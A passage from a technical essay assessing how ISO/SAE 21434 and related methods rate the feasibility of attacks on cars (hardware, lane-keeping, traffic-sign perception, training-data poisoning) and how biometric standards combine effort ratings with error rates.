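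The effect is large. Take an attack that needs an expert with specialised equipment, which adds up to 10 points, and nothing else beyond time. With the ISO/SAE bands applied to both totals, the ratings are:

| Time needed | Total with Common Criteria's time points | Total with ISO/SAE 21434's time points |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 14, medium | 14, medium |
| Two months | 17, medium | 27, very low |
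| Three months | 20, low | 27, very low |
| Four months | 23, low | 27, very low |
| Six months | 27, very low | 27, very low |

For attacks that take between one and five months, the ISO/SAE points overstate the effort relative to Common Criteria, which makes the risk look smaller. They also depend heavily on a guess, because few analysts can say in advance whether an untried attack will take four weeks or six, and that difference can move the rating by two bands.

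### Three methods that disagree

Annex G's other two methods don't measure effort in this way. The attack-vector method rates an attack only by how close the attacker has to be. Attacks over a network get "high", attacks from an adjacent network "medium", attacks that need local access "low", and attacks that need physical access "very low".

The third method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the IT industry uses to grade software flaws. It multiplies four weights, for attack vector (V), attack complexity (C), privileges required (P) and user interaction (U):

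E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Any result up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility. Breier and Hou point out that V is 0.20 for a physical attack, and that the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556. The highest result for a physical attack is therefore about 0.91. Under both methods, every attack that needs physical access is rated "very low", regardless of how well the manufacturer has protected the part. A secret key that anyone can read through an open debug port (an interface that engineers use for testing) gets the same rating as a key inside a chip that passed a security evaluation.

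For the headlamp, the attack through the diagnostic connector would get a risk value of 1 under these methods, compared with 4 under the points-based method.

Rating attacks by distance makes some sense, because far more people can reach a car over the internet than can open its bonnet, and an attacker who has to visit each car can't attack many. But this argument is about the number of attempts, and it fails when cars share secrets. Breier and Hou cite a 2016 study in which researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys out of control units from one group of manufacturers. With those keys, one intercepted radio signal was enough to clone a car's remote control. Reading the keys required physical access to a part the researchers already had, but the later attacks required no physical access to the victim's car.

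Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on automotive components, including that one. All ten needed physical access, so both methods would have rated them "very low". Because Breier and Hou chose the attacks by hand and included only successful ones, the selection can't show how often "very low" is wrong, but it does show that the rating itself doesn't indicate when it is wrong.

### First attacker or follower, owner or thief

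The points method can tell an open port from a protected key, but its result depends heavily on which attacker the analyst has in mind. Breier and Hou scored several hardware attacks on parts without special protection:

| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower, workshop access | Follower, brief access to a stranger's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
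| Disturbing the supply voltage to get past an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Recovering a key from power measurements | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

In the electromagnetic attack, a pulse disrupts the chip while it checks whether its software is genuine, so the chip accepts software it should reject. The attack gets all four feasibility ratings, although the chip is the same each time. If the impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

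The whole range comes from two inputs, time and access. The first attacker needs up to six months (17 points), while someone using the published method needs a week (1 point). Access adds no points for someone who owns the car or has bought a spare part, 4 for a workshop employee, and 10 for a stranger who would have to remove and refit the part unnoticed. Part of the range arises because the standard's time scale has no steps between one month and six months. If the first attacker needed two months, Common Criteria's time points would give a total of 17, or "medium".

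Breier and Hou call the result arbitrary. That is a little harsh, since the four scores measure different things and each may be correct. The problem is that ISO/SAE 21434 lets analysts choose among them. Smart-card evaluators must score identification and exploitation separately, but the car standard does not require this.

They propose that analysts always make the same assumptions. Analysts should assume the attacker is a follower, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and methods will spread in that time. They should also assume the widest access available to anyone who could cause the damage in question. This can include the car's owner, who may want to defeat a speed limiter or falsify the odometer. If every car uses the same cryptographic key, the attacker can work on a spare part for as long as they like. Analysts should not count a part as resistant to an attack until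 the manufacturer has suitable evidence, which for the most serious cases means reviewable test results.

These rules err on the safe side, but they leave most of the scale unused. For a follower with unlimited access, the attacks in the table score from 3 to 11, and the top band is so wide that they all rate "high". Only evidence can then distinguish a good part from a bad one. In Breier and Hou's worked example, an attack uses power measurements to target the keys inside a gateway's security module. Without evidence, the attack scores 8 and has a risk value of 5. With the supplier's evaluation summary, which supports an attack time of up to six months, it scores 27 and the risk value falls to 2. If the evidence had supported only one month, the score would have been 14.

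### Two ways to push a car out of its lane

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) found that knowledge of the target can matter as much as access. They compared two attacks on a lane-keeping system, only one of which requires confidential design data about the car's control system. In simulation, both attacks pushed the car about 1.25 metres off its intended path, past the 0.9 metres needed to leave the lane, and kept it outside the lane for about nine seconds.

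| Factor | Attack with design data | Attack without design data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21, low | 8, high |

Knowledge accounts for 7 of the 13 points between the two attacks' scores. That alone would have lowered the score to 14, or "medium". The other 6 points come from ud din and Ahmed's judgement that the second attack also takes less time and skill. The one-week estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't have to discover anything, so the score applies to someone repeating an attack that others have already worked out.

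Both attacks have severe impact, so the risk value is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. An analyst who knew only the first attack would have rated the risk two levels too low without making a scoring mistake. As with smart cards, the rating depends on the easiest attack anyone has thought of.

Ud din and Ahmed also tested cruder attacks, such as sending random values or freezing a sensor reading. They set seven detectors to raise false alarms 1 percent of the time and measured how much of each attack the best one flagged.

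| Attack | Share of the attack flagged by the best detector | Risk value under the standard | Risk value adjusted for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane attack without design data | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Frozen reading | 66% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replayed old readings | 79% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Blocked signal | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

The standard's calculation gives all five attacks the maximum value because none of the five factors covers detection. To adjust this value, ud din and Ahmed start from a formula that the standard offers as an alternative to the matrix, R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. They multiply I × F by the share of the attack that the best detector misses.

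They are right that a manufacturer should distinguish attacks its detectors catch from those its detectors miss, but the adjustment is doubtful. The simulated system takes a reading every millisecond, so a detector that flags 66 percent of a frozen signal will probably raise the alarm almost at once, and the formula then understates how well it detects the attack. Also, if the car has no safe way to react to an alarm, even perfect detection may not reduce the harm, yet the formula would lower the risk value to 1. It would be clearer to report separately the feasibility rating, the detection rate and what the car does after an alarm.

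### Whether the points can be added at all

Many critics of such schemes object to the arithmetic because the levels of each factor are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. An expert knows more than a proficient person, but nobody has measured how much more, or how that gap compares with the price of equipment such as a laser. Any set of numbers in the right order would represent the levels equally well, and different sets can produce different rankings of the same attacks.

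HEAVENS, another method that car companies use, can rank two attacks in the opposite order from ISO/SAE 21434. It leaves out elapsed time and numbers the levels of the other four factors from 0 to 3. Suppose one attack needs an expert, restricted information and moderate access, while another needs confidential information and bespoke equipment, with everything else at the lowest level. ISO/SAE 21434 gives the first attack 13 points and the second 14, so it rates the second as harder and puts it in a safer band. HEAVENS gives the first attack 5 points and the second 4, so it rates the first as harder.

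Röttgermann and colleagues compared the two methods across all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. They set elapsed time by a formula and matched the two sets of bands by judgement. The ratings agreed in 189 cases, or 74 percent, and never differed by more than one band. The choice of numbers therefore affects the ratings but doesn't make them random, at least when someone has deliberately aligned the scales.

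Risk matrices can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose a severe attack would cost €10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, while a major one would cost €200,000 and has a 1 in 50 chance. The expected losses are €10,000 and €4,000 a year. If analysts rate the feasibility of the first attack "very low" and of the second "high", the standard's example matrix gives them risk values of 2 and 4, so the smaller risk gets the higher value. The formula R = 1 + I × F doesn't avoid this problem. In ud din and Ahmed's results, "high" feasibility counts for exactly twice as much as "low", but nothing in the underlying points supports that ratio.

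A defender can reply that the points were meant as a convention for making similar decisions in similar cases, not as measurements, and that experts can adjust them when they produce silly results. This defence is fair for smart cards, where certification bodies share scored examples and revise them. It is weaker for cars, because most automotive companies use their own adaptations of the risk analysis, as Grimm and colleagues report.

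Breier and Hou offer a partial way round the arithmetic. They compare attack paths factor by factor, without adding anything. Let v(P) be the levels of the five factors that path P needs, and C(P) the set of damage scenarios it can cause. Path P′ dominates path P if

v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every factor, and C(P′) ⊇ C(P)

This means P′ is no harder than P in any respect and can do at least the same damage. P′ is therefore at least as feasible as P under any point table that keeps the levels in order, so analysts can conclude this before they assign any points.

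For example, if a key can be read through an open debug port, an attacker has an easier way to get it than recovering it from power measurements. The manufacturer should close the port before paying for specialist tests of the harder attack. Sometimes the manufacturer can't remove the easier path. An attacker who could crash a control unit with a precisely timed fault could also silence it by flooding the CAN bus, whose design leaves it open to flooding. Testing the unit against the fault would then achieve little, provided both attacks have the same consequences.

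The two lane-keeping attacks can also be compared without the points. The attack without design data needs no more of any factor than the other attack and has the same effect, so it is at least as feasible. Only the claim that it is two bands more feasible depends on the points.

Often, however, neither of two attacks dominates the other. Of two combinations of factor levels picked at random from the 1,280 that the Annex G table allows, one is at least as hard as the other in every factor only about 18 percent of the time. Real attacks may be comparable more often, as those in Breier and Hou's hardware table are when access is the same. But a manufacturer can't use dominance to determine whether a first attacker with unlimited access faces a harder task than a follower with a few minutes at a stranger's car, or whether the easiest remaining attack is hard enough.

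### How consistent the ratings are

Reports from industry suggest that analysts often disagree. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner and colleagues (2022) drew on their first months of applying the standard at a company that supplies car manufacturers directly. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they found that the points method gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues criticise this factor because it doesn't separate remote attacks from physical ones, and propose estimating it by simulation. Grimm and colleagues, drawing on their own projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, list consistency within and between organisations among the main unsolved problems.

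This is testimony from practitioners, and it fits what one would expect from the scales, but none of it includes a figure for how much two teams would differ in rating the same attack. Breier and Hou haven't measured this for their own method either, and say a study with independent teams is still to come.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that automates the analysis by constructing attack paths and rating their feasibility. The supplier UAES and the manufacturer Xiaomi use it, and it has produced more than 8,200 attack trees. In four automotive projects, penetration testers confirmed 11 attack paths that the system had identified. These tests are good evidence that it finds real attacks, but they don't show that its effort ratings are accurate.

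### A rating as a requirement

Disagreement about ratings will matter more if companies start writing the ratings into contracts. The working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 has drafted a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a part should have once its security measures are in place. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes it as a way for customers to tell suppliers how strong those measures should be.

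Lightman (2025), who co-chairs the project, gives an example in *Overview of PAS 8475*. A manufacturer orders a component from a supplier for a system in which a secure gateway protects the component. The manufacturer sets a target of "TAF 1" for the component's communication path, which means security measures must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The supplier can choose the measures, and the manufacturer doesn't have to reveal its system's architecture.

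The supplement also develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thorough the engineering process has to be. Targeted attack feasibility concerns the result instead, and was due to appear only in an informative annex, so companies could ignore it and still comply. The working group had expected to publish in early 2026, but DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475 Road vehicles* (2026) is still a draft, dated July, and Breier and Hou describe the supplement as under publication.

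A supplier and its customer can disagree about whether a part meets a target of "medium" if they assume different attackers. Suppose a supplier delivers a chip that is open to the electromagnetic attack. If the supplier assumes a first attacker, it can report 27 points, two bands better than the target. If the customer assumes a follower who owns the car, it would calculate 11 points and conclude that the chip misses the target. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the customer withholds the architecture, because the supplier may not know who can reach the part or for how long.

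The target also does not determine who checks the result. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) lists common complaints about independent laboratory evaluation, including that it is slow, expensive and hard to extend to the variety of parts in a car. Breier and Hou propose that the parties agree in advance whether the supplier may document the resistance or must demonstrate it in tests, and that they rate the part as unprotected until that evidence arrives. The contract would also need to state which attacker the rating assumes and how much access that attacker has.

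## Attacks on driving perception, as researchers have scored them

An attacker can make a car misread the road without touching its electronics, for instance by pointing a laser at a traffic light or sticking printed patches on a sign. Researchers have published dozens of such attacks, each with its own assumptions about what the attacker knows and owns. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried to make them comparable by rating them under ISO/SAE 21434. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review article.)

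The review covers 42 papers on the security of a car's camera system, from the lens through image processing to the software that recognises objects. Four of the papers only propose defences, which leaves 38 attacks. The results table also lists 38, but the text gives the number as 35. The review excludes general work on adversarial examples, which other surveys cover, so it includes only a few sticker attacks.

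### Turning a threat model into points

Kühr and colleagues kept the standard's points for expertise and equipment but changed the other three factors:

- Knowledge of the target: a black-box attack gets 0 points, a gray-box attack (the attacker knows part of the system) gets 5, and a white-box attack gets 11. They took this from the threat model in each paper.
- Window of opportunity: the points depend on the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack. Up to 100 metres gets 0, up to 10 metres 1, up to 1 metre 4, and up to 10 centimetres 10. An attack on images already inside the car's software counts as "remote" and also gets 10.
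- Elapsed time: they left this out, because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which in their view distorts the meaning of the factor.

They numbered impact (I) and feasibility (F) from 1 to 4 and combined them into a risk value. The printed formula amounts to

R = max(round(I × F / 16) × 5, 1)

This can only give 1 or 5, because it rounds before it multiplies. Their risk table contains all five values and matches a different formula, if halves round up:

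R = max(round(5 × I × F / 16), 1)

The misplaced bracket is therefore probably a misprint that didn't affect the ratings.

Thirteen attacks scored as high risk (4 or 5), 12 as medium (3) and 13 as low (1 or 2). Four attacks scored 5, the maximum. Two use a projector, one points a laser at traffic lights, and one disrupts the camera with invisible infrared light. All four are black-box attacks, tested at distances of up to 10 or 100 metres.

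### How the scoring choices affect the ranking

Leaving out elapsed time can only make an attack look easier, because Kühr and colleagues kept the standard's bands for the total. The two projector attacks need an expert with specialised equipment and score 11 and 10 points. Adding the standard's points for time gives:

| Time the attack takes | Projector attack tested within 10 m | Projector attack tested within 100 m | Risk value of both |
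|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 11, high | 10, high | 5 |
| Up to a week | 12, high | 11, high | 5 |
| Up to a month | 15, medium | 14, medium | 4 |
| Up to six months | 28, very low | 27, very low | 1 |

Breier and Hou recommend assuming that the attacker is a follower. Leaving out time has the same effect here as assuming a follower who needs at most a week. But a follower usually also needs less skill, and the review still rates the projector attacks as expert work, so the scores seem to combine a follower's time with a first attacker's expertise.

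The points for knowledge are harder to defend. "White-box" describes what researchers knew when they built an attack, which may differ from what an attacker has to know about the car. A transfer attack, for example, may require full knowledge only of the substitute model. An attack by an expert with specialised equipment from 100 metres away scores 21 ("low") if it is classed as white-box, but 10 ("high") if it is classed as black-box.

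Attackers can also acquire the missing knowledge. In the lane-keeping simulation by ud din and Ahmed, the attacker used only recorded driving data to estimate the largest error the car's monitor would treat as normal, and the estimate was within 1 percent of the true value. Breier and Hou note that side channels can reveal the parameters of a machine-learning model, so someone with a spare control unit might extract the model from it. In such cases, the evaluator should score the effort of obtaining the knowledge instead of adding a fixed 11 points.

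The distances partly reflect each research team's goal. One infrared attack gets 10 points for access because its inventors wanted to fool face recognition and tested it from less than 10 centimetres away. The infrared attack with the maximum risk value gets 1 point because its inventors tested it on a car's camera from up to 10 metres away. The difference is therefore weak evidence of the distance at which infrared light could disturb a given camera.

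For "remote" attacks, the 10 points represent the effort of an entire break-in. One attack that alters images inside the car's software scores 16 to 18 points and has a risk value of 4. If the break-in took 9 points more effort than the review allows, the rating would fall to "very low" and the risk value to 1.

The ratings also apply to cameras in general, although the same attack can do more harm to one camera than to another. When Kühr and colleagues tested a blinding attack, which overwhelms the sensor with bright light, switching on the camera's high-dynamic-range mode greatly reduced the blinded area.

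### A poisoning attack with measured costs

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attack instead of assigning points. They trained a small neural network to recognise German traffic signs, then trained it again after poisoning half of the training images to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes the model give the wrong answer when its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small patch of pixels. They used ready-made attack code from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library.

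Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. The second figure seems to describe images that contain the backdoor, since Schröder and Breier explain that the model gives those images the wrong label. If accuracy were that low on ordinary images, the developer would notice at the first test and discard the model. If the figure does describe backdoored images, an attacker would also have to put the pattern on real signs, and the measurements don't include that work.

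The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9 percent of the processor's capacity and about 8 GB of graphics memory. A step is a sub-goal, such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute model. Schröder and Breier counted ten steps for what the attacker has to know, six for reaching the goal and five for aiming the attack at a particular label.

They decided against merging these figures into one effort value because they knew of no common measure for steps, seconds, percentages and megabytes. They also had no measurements of other attacks to compare with. Keeping the figures separate avoids the exchange rates built into a point table. An evaluator can still rank two attacks if one requires no more than the other on every measure. Breier and Hou later proposed this kind of comparison.

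The individual figures are less precise than they look. The 1,037 seconds include the computer time for training the network and running the attack, but not the hours a person spends learning the method. The steps vary in difficulty, so 21 easy ones may take less work than five hard ones. The memory figure may mostly reflect the size of the graphics card. Schröder and Breier used an 8 GB card and a network built with Keras, and the software that usually runs Keras networks reserves nearly all of a card's memory by default.

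Their damage score contains an error. They inverted four performance measures, each between 0 and 1, and added them to get 4.62. The sum can't be more than 4, and the numbers they report add up to 3.89.

A larger gap is that they didn't estimate the effort of getting access to half of the training data. The image collection they describe has 133,000 pictures, so half would be more than 60,000. They also didn't report whether a smaller share would have been enough, although one of their research questions was how little effort an attacker needs to do a given amount of damage.

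A rough score with the ISO/SAE points shows how much depends on access:

| Factor | Anyone can upload training images | Manufacturer keeps the images on internal servers |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3, high | 20, low |

The second column is probably still too low, because breaking into the servers would also take time. Schröder and Breier rated the attack a critical risk and its effort low. Their ratings fit a manufacturer that accepts images from strangers, but their measurements can't support those ratings for a manufacturer that doesn't.

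### Ratings in words

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) also rate feasibility, but without points. They combine a safety analysis with the risk analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 and apply both to neural networks in highly automated cars. Of nine threats, they rate one "high", six "medium" and two "low", with a reason of a few words for each.

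Pavlitska and colleagues rate only the poisoning attack "high", citing "easy injection". In their scenario, the attacker uploads manipulated images into a training dataset, which assumes the access that Schröder and Breier left out. Pavlitska and colleagues list the training pipeline among the car's assets but set it aside because the limitations of neural networks don't affect it directly, so they never analyse how the attacker would gain access to it.

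The other reasons are of different kinds. A sticker that makes a car invisible to the network is rated "medium" because the attacker has to get close, which concerns effort. Two threats are "medium" because the input is rare, which is closer to a frequency. Another is "low" because a monitor could detect it. A reader can't tell from the rating alone whether an attack is difficult, unusual or easy to catch.

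The sticker's rating also depends heavily on the method. The standard's attack-vector method would rate it "very low" if it counts as an attack that needs physical access. Under the points method, a proficient attacker (3) who needs only a printer (0), public information (0) and easy access (1) would score 4, which is "high". Pavlitska and colleagues rate it "medium", between these two results, and their short explanation gives no way to decide which rating is right.

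### Tests on commercial cars

Early road tests suggested that attacks on signs would work well. *DARTS* (2018) reports success rates above 90 percent when a car drove past doctored signs, though the target was an academic model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in real driving conditions.

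In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They chose three published methods for hiding a sign from a car and built two versions of each, using different public machine learning models. They drove the cars past the doctored signs three times for each combination of car and sign.

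| Car and sign | Combinations that worked | Successful runs | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | no |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 | yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 | yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer attacks in the original papers. The two combinations that worked did so every time.

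All 30 combinations would get the same feasibility rating under Kühr and colleagues' rules. The attack scores 0 points each for requiring no knowledge of the car's software, using printed patches and working at an ordinary driving distance. Even if devising the patches takes an expert, which adds 6 points, the total of 6 still means "high" feasibility. Yet 28 of the 30 combinations never worked. The points measure the effort of attempting an attack, and they measure the effort of a successful attack only if it works on that product.

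Wang and colleagues think the low success rate may be largely due to what they call spatial memorization. Three of the cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

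P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(fake sign registers) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances, a hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time would succeed on only 35 percent of drives, because it has to work every time. A fake sign that works 10 percent of the time would succeed on 65 percent, because it has to work only once. Real camera frames aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Using their own measures, Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90 percent or so to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

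Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. Every attack failed on Car 1, which didn't remember stop signs, and the only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which did. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter at least as much.

Wang and colleagues tested only at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so the pattern across 28 combinations is much stronger evidence than the result for any single combination. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

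Two of the same researchers later worked on an attack that makes a car detect a sign where there is none. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or street art to people. They tested two commercial cars, with ten runs for each scenario, using fake signs for a 5 km/h speed limit and for children crossing. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97 percent of runs. This is compatible with the earlier 6.67 percent, since memory helps an attacker who adds a sign and hinders one who hides it. But the attack method was also new, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from memory.

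The new attack also took less computing time, generating a picture in 27 minutes, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two older methods. In digital tests on eight recognition models, it succeeded 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the 47-minute method. All three times get 0 points under ISO/SAE 21434 because they are shorter than a day, so the rating can't distinguish the strong attack from the weak one.

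Its score for knowledge is also ambiguous. Ma and colleagues designed the attack with full knowledge of a public model, then used it on cars they knew nothing about. Under Kühr and colleagues' rules, an attack by an expert with ordinary equipment would score 17 points if the evaluator goes by the design and 6 if by the road test. The road test seems the better basis because it shows what the attacker needed to know about the car.

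Much of the research still takes place away from traffic. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports tests of doctored signs printed on A4 paper, some of them photographed from half a metre away. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which printed strips were put on a real 35 mph sign, which was then photographed from up to 4.6 metres away. Ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and models trained with a new defence did so in 12. A car at 35 mph covers 4.6 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so most of its chances to read the sign come when it is farther away. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles and lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

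Misreading a sign may not change how a car drives. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), earlier researchers found that attacks causing more than 70 percent of detections to fail could have no effect on driving once the tests included tracking, planning and control. Ma and colleagues tested this with fake stop signs in a simulator. Their attack made the car stop in all ten trials, while older attacks never did, because the car recognised the signs they produced only at short range.

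### Whether a crude ranking is good enough

A defender of these ratings can reply that planning a test doesn't require exact scores. A manufacturer can't try all 38 attacks in the review, so it makes sense to begin with those that need no inside knowledge and work from a distance. Attacks that take little effort are also usually easy to test, which is another reason to try them first, even if the ranking is only roughly right. Few people would object to postponing an attack that needs several custom-built devices within 10 centimetres of the camera.

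This is a good argument for using ratings to decide which attacks to test first, but a weaker one for using them to decide which to skip. If testers try only the top-rated attacks, they won't find out whether a low-rated one works. The bands are also too wide to help with the hardest choices. Pavlitska and colleagues rate five of their nine threats as high risk, including all three that involve deliberately manipulated images.

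Ranking attacks by effort can also give a different order from ranking them by the threat they pose to a product. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the two attacks that detectors caught almost completely scored 1 point each, while the one they almost entirely missed scored 8.

Laboratory success rates may not rank attacks any better. Of the three methods that Wang and colleagues tested, the one with the highest reported transfer rate (89.8 percent) failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest (18.9 percent) worked in one of ten. Three methods are too few to show that laboratory rankings are wrong, but these results give a manufacturer little reason to rely on such rankings.

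To check a ranking by effort, researchers would have to compare it with the effort attackers actually spend. They could pick five attacks rated "high" and five rated "low" or "very low", and give each to a separate team that doesn't know the rating. Every team would attack the same camera system with the same limit on hours and money, and record how much of each it used before its first success. An attack that never worked would count as harder than any that did.

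By chance alone, all five "high" attacks would take less effort than all five of the others only once in 252 times. A mixed result would show that the ranking is less reliable than its bands suggest. The researchers should also have at least two people rate the attacks independently beforehand, because a ranking that changes with the rater can't guide a test plan.

A manufacturer can do a smaller version of this in its ordinary work. With a budget for 13 tests, it could run ten on the attacks with the highest ratings and three on attacks drawn at random from the rest. If any of those three attacks succeeded, the manufacturer would have found a real weakness that it would have missed by testing only the top-rated attacks. If all three failed, that would be weak evidence for the ranking, but the manufacturer could combine it with results from later products.

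## Face and fingerprint recognition: effort ratings beside error rates

Researchers studying attacks on driving perception have either rated the effort an attack takes or measured how often it works, and the two results can seldom be combined. Evaluators of face and fingerprint recognition products already have a way to combine them. Most of these products use machine learning, both to compare a face with a stored one and to spot fakes, so their evaluations show how a learned component can be given both an effort rating and a success rate.

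Attackers have two main routes. In a presentation attack, they show the sensor a fake, such as a silicone fingerprint or a mask. In an injection attack, they bypass the sensor and feed the software fake data, such as a deepfake video in place of the camera's picture. Injection attacks have become more attractive as defences against presentation attacks have improved. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the test laboratory CLR Labs explained that the best detectors easily recognise a video shown to the camera on a screen.

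An attack species is a class of fakes made by the same method. Silicone fingerprints made in the same way but with different people's ridge patterns are one species, and gelatine ones are another.

### A success rate for each recipe

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), an international standard usually cited as ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers tests of presentation attacks. Evaluators have to report results for each species separately. For the component that spots fakes, they calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes of one species that the detector takes for genuine:

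APCER = 1 − (1/N) × Σ Resᵢ

N is the number of times evaluators presented a fake of that species. Resᵢ is 1 if the detector classified presentation i as an attack and 0 if it classified the presentation as genuine. If the detector catches 92 of 100 silicone fingerprints, the APCER for that species is 8 percent.

A fake that gets past the detector still has to pass quality checks and match the victim's stored record. Evaluators of a complete system therefore report the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of fakes of one species that the system accepts as the victim.

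The standard connects these rates to effort through attack potential. Let A(AP) be the set of tested species with an attack potential of AP or less. The rates "at the given attack potential" are then

APCER at AP = highest APCER of any species in A(AP)

IAPAR at AP = highest IAPAR of any species in A(AP)

ISO/IEC's *Detekce biometrického prezentačního útoku* (2024), the Czech edition of the same standard, gives a formula for the first. It defines the second in words, as the rate of the most successful species "with attack potential AP". That phrase presumably also covers easier species.

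An IAPAR of 4 percent at the "basic" level means that the most successful tested recipe requiring no more than basic effort fooled the system in 4 percent of attempts. Raising the level can only add recipes to the set, so the rate stays the same or goes up. Rates for several levels form a rough, stepwise version of S(e), the chance that an attack succeeds at effort e. However, both rates are optional, so a laboratory can comply with the standard without linking its success rates to effort.

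### Why evaluators report the worst species

ISO/IEC illustrates the problem with averages by comparing two systems, each tested against the same ten species. System 1 detects every fake of nine species but misses every fake of the tenth. System 2 detects 85 percent of the fakes of each species. The last row below adds the assumption that the tenth species is too hard for the attackers in question.

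| Attack success | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten species | 10% | 15% |
| Worst species | 100% | 15% |
| Worst species within the attackers' reach, if the tenth is too hard for them | 0% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but anyone who discovers the recipe for the tenth species can get in every time. ISO/IEC recommends using the maximum for security decisions because attackers will choose the fake most likely to work among those they can make. The last row shows why the effort level also matters. System 1 is the better choice unless attackers can make the tenth species, in which case it is the worse one.

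Attackers may not know which fake works best. ISO/IEC acknowledges that those who pick at random, or pick whatever is easiest to make, would succeed less often than the maximum rate. An average would suit this case if it weighted each species of fake by its share of real attempts, but evaluators rarely know those shares. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate for each of three simulated attack types and an overall rate that weights them equally. The overall rate predicts an attacker's success only if attackers try all three equally often.

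Chance variation also inflates the maximum, especially when each species is tested only a few times. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of the fakes of every species. If a laboratory tests ten species with 20 presentations each, the worst observed rate will average about 13 percent. With 1,000 presentations each, it would average about 6 percent. A laboratory that tries many species a few times each will therefore tend to make a product look worse than one that tries only a few species. Overstating the miss rate is at least safer than understating it, and ISO/IEC sees the maximum as a partial allowance for fakes that nobody tested.

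The IAPAR also depends on how closely a sample has to match the stored record. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a very strict setting accepts no fakes but turns away 65 percent of genuine users, while a looser one accepts 41 percent of fakes and turns away 1 percent of genuine users. A low IAPAR therefore means little unless the report also gives the share of genuine users turned away. The standard requires both rates and their sum, which is 65 percent for the strict setting and 42 percent for the looser one. The sum is less useful than the separate rates because it counts turning away a genuine user and accepting a fake as equally bad.

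### Functional tests and penetration tests

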